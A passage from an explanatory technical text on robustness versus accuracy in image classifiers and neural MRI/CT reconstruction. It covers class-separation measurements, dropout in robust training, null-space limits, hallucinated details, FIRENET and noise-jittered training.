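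Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict isn't inherent in real images. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image collections by finding, for each test image, the nearest training image of another class. Distance here means the largest change to any one pixel value:

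| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy training images, images from different classes are all separated by more than twice the attack size, r. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists when classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member, and a perturbation smaller than r can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. Dividing an input's distance to each class by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so the classifier is also smooth.

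The measurements cover only the images in these collections, and rarer images might lie closer together. The proof also relies on the distance to every possible image of a class, which no one knows. With a finite training set, the rule just copies the label of the nearest training image, which may be wrong for a new one. The reply weakens the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs, but it doesn't show how to learn a classifier that has both. A good classifier also exists in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, but finding it takes many more examples.

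### Adding dropout to robust training

Yang and colleagues argued that existing training methods were responsible for part of the conflict, because robust networks overfit badly. They therefore added dropout, at a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Besides adversarial training, they tried robust self-training, which combines the losses on unaltered and perturbed images, and TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, with the strongest TRADES penalty they tried:

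| Training method | SVHN, no dropout | SVHN, dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.66% | 1.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 54.17% | 57.90% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| Robust self-training | 51.39% | 55.22% | 41.75% | 40.24% |
| TRADES | 58.12% | 63.24% | 48.58% | 52.32% |

Dropout alone gave no protection, consistent with the earlier MNIST experiments. Combined with robust training, it helped all three methods on SVHN but only TRADES on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy on unaltered images in every case, by 0.06 to 2.8 percentage points.

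Dropout's effect on smoothness was equally mixed. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the local Lipschitz constant from 26 to 32 for adversarial training and from 24 to 34 for robust self-training, but lowered it from 13 to 8 for TRADES. These results contradict their statement that dropout lowered the constant for all methods.

Dropout consistently reduced overfitting in the robustly trained networks. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, it shrank the gap between accuracy on perturbed training images and perturbed test images from 43 to 26 points. Early stopping also reduces this kind of overfitting, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare the two, so training for less time might provide some of the same benefit.

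## Limits on accurate and stable image reconstruction

A classifier receives a complete image, but a medical imaging method has to reconstruct the image from a scanner's incomplete and noisy measurements, which is an inverse problem. If two different images produce nearly the same measurements, no method can reconstruct both accurately and remain stable to small changes in the measurements. This limit applies regardless of the network's size or how it was trained.

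### Fewer measurements than unknowns

We write the image as a list x of N pixel values and the measurements as a list y of m numbers, with

y = Ax + e,

where the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image. All N coefficients together determine the image, but measuring them takes time, so fast scans measure only some of them. As *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, the measurements then generally don't determine the image, even without noise.

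Suppose a scan of a four-pixel row misses only the fastest wave pattern, which alternates between positive and negative. The images (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) then give identical measurements, because their difference, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), is a multiple of the missing pattern. For an image x with N pixels and m measurements Ax, the changes to x that leave Ax unchanged form the null space of A, which has at least N − m dimensions. If the image is 256 by 256 pixels and the scan measures a quarter of the coefficients, that is 49,152 of 65,536 dimensions.

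A reconstruction method has to fill this gap with assumptions about what images look like. Many classical methods assume that the image is sparse, meaning that a few simple patterns add up to nearly all of it. A network learns its assumptions from the training images.

### A limit for every method

Let Ψ be any function that turns measurements into images. Suppose that it recovers two images x and x′ to within δ, and that their measurements differ by at most δ. Each output lies within δ of the true image, so the two outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2δ apart. Dividing by the difference in the measurements gives

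Lipschitz constant ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2δ)/δ.

If the images are a distance of 1 apart and δ = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is at least 98. A change of 0.01 in the measurements can then change the reconstruction by 0.98.

We can also fix the Lipschitz constant L and ask how accurate the method can be. If the measurements differ by at most δ, the error for at least one of the two images is at least (‖x − x′‖ − Lδ)/2. With the same distance of 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives:

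| Lipschitz constant | Smallest possible value of the larger error |
|---|---|
| 98 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 0 (constant output) | 0.50 |

Weight decay, dropout and adversarial training can therefore lower the Lipschitz constant below 98 only if the network no longer distinguishes x from x′ accurately. Ridge regression also gives up accuracy for stability when it discards most of the signal in weak directions. Unlike the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues for classifiers of fixed size, this limit applies to networks of every size and to methods that don't use networks. The limit doesn't matter, however, if one of the two images never occurs in practice.

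### Details that appear or disappear

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025) develops this argument into a theory of how reconstruction fails. ("Kernel" means null space.) With an error of η allowed in the images and a difference of ε in the measurements, the lower bound becomes (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/ε.

Recovering one image too well can cause an error in another. Suppose that x′ shows a brain with a tumour, x shows the same brain without it, and the difference lies in the null space. Both images then give the same measurements, so a method that recovers x′ perfectly also puts a tumour into x, and one that recovers x perfectly misses the tumour in x′. Gottschling and colleagues call false but realistic-looking details hallucinations. A real tumour will seldom lie exactly in the null space, but if it changes the measurements by only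 0.01, noise of that size can hide it or create a false one.

Standard training can make such errors likely. Suppose the tumour has strength 1 and occurs in 1% of patients with these measurements. Averaging the two images in proportion to their frequency gives the lowest average squared error, so every patient's reconstruction contains a tumour at 1% of its true strength. The average squared error is only 0.0099, but the method misses every tumour. This may help explain a finding of the 2019 fastMRI challenge, run by Facebook and New York University. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, networks that scored well on standard measures of image quality tended to miss small but medically relevant abnormalities.

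If a reconstruction method is continuous and one change in the measurements causes a large error, then all sufficiently similar changes do too, and random noise will sometimes produce one of them. This could still be extremely rare. For example, random noise almost never caused the small digit classifier to misclassify an image.

### Stability tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at different angles. To find a harmful perturbation r of the image x, they used gradient ascent to maximise

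½‖f(A(x + r)) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where f is the network and λ here sets how strongly the search favours small perturbations. They also added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images and checked whether the details survived reconstruction. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the image.

| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
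|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% measured | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% measured | Severe distortion | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% measured | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No change |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% measured | Not reported | Heavily blurred | Worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | Moderate instability | Not reported | Worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles | Not reported | All lost | Much worse |

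The better a network preserved details, the less stable it tended to be to tiny perturbations, as one would expect from the null-space argument. Med 50 and Ell 50 have the same architecture, but Med 50 was trained on medical images and Ell 50 only on images of ellipses. Ell 50 erased every added symbol and letter. Training data isn't the whole explanation, though, because Deep MRI preserved the symbols without having seen any in training.

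The largest perturbation for Deep MRI produced a picture that a doctor would dismiss as impossible. A smaller, invisible one was more worrying in one respect, because it produced a wrong but believable picture. Antun and colleagues caution that six networks are too few for a general conclusion and that such artefacts might be rare in practice.

Each network was compared with a classical method based on sparsity, which reconstructed the perturbed images without trouble. But the perturbations were chosen to harm the network, so this comparison doesn't show how the classical method would cope with perturbations chosen to harm that method instead.

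### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

The null-space argument limits what any method can achieve. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, asked a different question: if an accurate network exists, can an algorithm find it? They studied networks that solve standard sparse reconstruction problems, such as finding the x that minimises

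λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂.

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, as in the lasso. For any A and any finite set of measurements, a network exists that solves the problem as accurately as one likes. But for every whole number K of at least 3, they constructed a class of well-conditioned problems with these properties:

- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee a network correct to K digits with probability above ½.
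- Some algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data in some cases.
- Some algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 2 digits from a single training datum.

"K digits" means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. The theorem covers every architecture and every way of training, so no form of regularisation can remove the barrier.

As in the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, the barrier comes from inexact inputs. The entries of A may have infinitely many digits, as the cosines in a Fourier transform often do. Each training datum in the theorem contains approximations of A and of a measurement vector, accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ for some n. "Arbitrarily many data" therefore means more approximations of the same problem, at increasing precision, not scans of more patients.

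A small example, simpler than the actual proof, shows why this matters. Suppose that a scanner takes one measurement of two pixels, y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and that y = 1. We want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|, which uses only the pixel with the larger coefficient:

| Coefficients (a₁, a₂) | Solution, to five decimal places |
|---|---|
| (1.000001, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1.000001) | (0, 1) |

An algorithm that reads five decimal places can't tell the two cases apart. However many digits it reads, there are some cases it can't decide, and for those it can do no better than choose at random. The compromise (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.71 in both cases. If y is 0.001 instead of 1, all the errors shrink by a factor of 1,000, so the limit on accuracy can occur at any chosen digit.

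Yet a very simple network is correct in each case. One outputs (y/a₁, 0) and the other outputs (0, y/a₂). Both have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, so they are stable to errors in y, but the algorithm can't determine which one to use.

Boche (2025) found that an idealised machine that handles exact real numbers could provide trustworthy solvers for inverse problems under fairly general conditions. Digital computers can't guarantee this to the same degree.

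### The barrier in a numerical example

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a matrix of 19 rows and 20 columns, built from cosines, and solutions with six nonzero entries. They tested LISTA, a trainable version of a classical iterative algorithm, and FIRENET, a network of their own design. The LISTA networks learned from 8,000 examples. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the distance between each network's output and the true solution:

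| Accuracy that no algorithm can guarantee | Precision of the inputs | Error of LISTA | Error of FIRENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.2999690 | 0.2597827 |
| 10⁻¹ | 2⁻³⁰ | 0.3000000 | 0.2598052 |
| 10⁻³ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 |
| 10⁻³ | 2⁻³⁰ | 0.0030000 | 0.0025980 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2⁻³⁰ | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks miss the stated accuracy every time but achieve one fewer digit of accuracy. Increasing the precision of the inputs from about a thousandth to a billionth does not change this.

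We cannot tell from the theorem at which digit the barrier lies for a real scanner, or whether there is one. For a class with K = 10, an algorithm could get eight digits right from a single datum, which is far more than a medical image needs. The theorem also concerns the exact solution of a sparse problem, and that solution may not be the true image. In the two-pixel example, both candidate solutions are equally sparse and fit the measurement almost perfectly, so on the available evidence the wrong one is no worse a reconstruction than the right one.

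The theorem limits how accurately an algorithm can compute certain networks. Some of these networks are stable, so the theorem does not rule out stable networks. Colbrook and colleagues present it as a partial explanation of why training produces unstable networks, but the null-space argument more directly explains the distortions that Antun and colleagues found.

### A condition that makes both possible

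The null space causes trouble only if it contains, or nearly contains, the difference between two plausible images. Colbrook and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network if the images are sparse and A satisfies a condition that rules this out. In its simplest form, the condition requires that for every vector v and every choice of s entries,

‖v_chosen‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s) · ‖v_rest‖₁ + γ‖Av‖₂,

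with a fixed ρ below 1 and a fixed γ. If v lies in the null space, the last term is zero. The inequality then prevents a few entries from holding most of v, so every invisible change has to be spread over many entries.

When s = 1, the condition fails for a scanner that measures x₁ + x₂, because the null space contains (1, −1) and the condition would require 1 ≤ ρ. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same measurement. If another scanner's null space contains only multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1), the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 3ρ, which holds with ρ = 1/3. Two different images with one nonzero entry each differ in at most two entries, so they always give different measurements on this scanner.

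For sparse images, the condition implies that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖Ax − Ax′‖

for some constant C. If C = 5, images that are a distance of 1 apart have measurements at least 0.2 apart. For a method with errors of 0.01, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant allowed by the earlier argument can then be as low as 0.98/0.2 = 4.9, instead of 98.

Photographs and scans are nearly sparse in wavelets, which are localised patterns of different sizes, though not in pixels. The full theorem allows a different number of large coefficients for each size of wavelet. Colbrook and colleagues also gave a rule for choosing Fourier measurements at random so that the condition holds with high probability.

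Their algorithm then constructs a FIRENET, short for "fast iterative restarted network". It gets the weights from A and the expected sparsity by writing out the steps of an optimisation method as layers, so it doesn't need to fit them to training images. Weight decay and dropout have no part in it. If the noise and the image's distance from being sparse add up to at most about δ, the error is at most a constant times

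δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where the number of layers is proportional to n. Going from n = 5 to n = 10 lowers the second term from 0.007 to 0.00005.

In tests with 2% noise and 15% of the measurements, the FIRENET's error fell exponentially with depth until it reached the level set by the noise. Colbrook and colleagues also searched for perturbations that would harm a FIRENET. They used the same image and scan as for AUTOMAP, with perturbations at least as large, and the error stayed at about the size of the perturbation or below. A FIRENET that took AUTOMAP's distorted output as its starting guess repaired the image.

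The guarantee says little about an image that is far from sparse, because δ is then large.

### Training with added noise

Ordinary networks can also be quite stable. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared more than 25 networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method biased towards images with few abrupt changes. They searched for the worst perturbation for each network and for the classical method.

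The training recipe included weight decay to limit overfitting and jittering, which adds fresh random noise to the measurements in every epoch. The tasks ranged from recovering signals of 256 numbers from 100 measurements to reconstructing real knee MRI scans from about 17% of the Fourier coefficients. On every task, some networks were at least as robust to worst-case noise as the classical method. With moderate or strong random noise, the networks were more accurate than the classical method.

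Genzel and colleagues tested networks that reconstruct images of ellipses from Fourier measurements. Worst-case noise of up to 3% caused almost no visible errors, but stronger noise produced false ellipses. When they gave the classical method the same measurements, the false ellipses appeared there too, so the perturbation had put evidence for them into the measurements. Perturbations designed for the classical method did not transfer to the networks.

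A network that alternates between correcting the image and comparing it with the measurements remained robust when trained with added noise, but when trained without it, its error rose steeply at about 15% worst-case noise. Genzel and colleagues suggest that a lack of noise in training may explain some of the earlier failures. It can't explain all of them, because AUTOMAP's training data contained a little noise. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* also reports that classical sparse methods are sensitive to small perturbations and that networks can be more robust.

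### When added noise is enough

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) proves that adding noise during training gives the best possible robustness in a simple denoising problem. The image x lies in a known d-dimensional subspace, the measurement y is x plus Gaussian noise, and an adversary can add any perturbation of length up to ε to y. The method must be linear, f(y) = Hy with a symmetric matrix H.

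The best such method projects y onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor α, which falls as ε rises. For images with an average squared length of 1 and noise whose part in the subspace has an average squared length of 0.04, their formulas give:

| Length of attack ε | Best factor α | Squared error without attack | Squared error under attack | Error under attack if α stays at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
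| 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |

Once the adversary can cancel the whole image, the best method is a network that always outputs zero. When the adversary is too weak to do this, greater robustness always reduces accuracy on unperturbed measurements.

Training with noise w of variance σ² per pixel finds the best α if σ is chosen correctly. The reason is that the noise acts as a penalty:

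average of ‖H(y + w) − x‖² = average of ‖Hy − x‖² + σ²‖H‖²,

where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a linear method, jittering is therefore exactly an L2 penalty on the weights, and a correctly tuned L2 penalty is the best defence in this problem. In a deep network the two differ. For small noise, jittering acts approximately like the Jacobian penalty, while weight decay penalises each weight separately.

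Jittering isn't always optimal for other scanners. If A transmits some directions more strongly than others, the best robust method seems to shrink each direction by a slightly different amount than jittering does. Krainovic and colleagues conjectured the best method for this case, and its difference from jittering was small in simulations.

They then trained U-nets, a common type of image-to-image network. For removing noise from photographs, jittering was as effective as adversarial training. For deblurring and for MRI with a quarter of the measurements, it made the networks more robust, but less so than adversarial training did. Jittering took about as much computation as ordinary training, whereas adversarial training multiplied the computation by the number of steps used to find each perturbation. At high noise levels, jittering also produced smoother images, which may lose fine detail.

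Colbrook and colleagues demonstrated such a loss by training two U-nets on ellipses, one without noise and one with noise. The U-net trained with noise was stable to worst-case perturbations, but it almost entirely erased a small detail they added that was unlike anything in the training set. A FIRENET kept the detail and was also stable.

This result is compatible with the robustness that Genzel and colleagues measured. If all plausible images consist of ellipses, few pairs of them produce nearly the same measurements, and a network can reconstruct them all accurately and stably by treating other details as noise. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether those details might include something important, such as a tumour.

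The amount of noise also determines how accurate a method can be. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) argues that networks struggle to reach high accuracy when the noise is very small, but can be very robust relative to the noise when it is large.

### Hallucinations in practice

Hallucinations also occur without an adversary. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, radiologists noticed that one network had drawn a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples, and that others had turned abnormalities into normal-looking brain structures. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review from 2025, warns that the risk grows as scans become faster and take fewer measurements. It adds that excessive smoothing can imitate a sign of cancer in one part of the prostate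 and hide subtle findings in another.

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) developed a method to estimate how much of the detail in a given reconstruction is hallucinated. It splits the image into wavelets and similar patterns and makes an estimate for each, without assuming a particular distribution of errors. They tested the method on astronomical images and also gave theoretical reasons why U-shaped networks are prone to hallucinations.

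Other researchers are trying to calculate the unavoidable error. If two plausible images have the same measurements, every method has an error of at least half the distance between them on one of the two, so the largest such distance gives a worst-case limit. This limit can be too pessimistic if one of the images is rare. In the tumour example, the worst-case error is at least 0.5, but the lowest average squared error is 0.0099. *Average kernel sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) therefore develops computable bounds based on averages, and *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) combines theoretical limits with provable methods for assessing hallucinations. But an average bound can't replace the worst-case one in medicine, because the rare image may be what the scan was meant to find.
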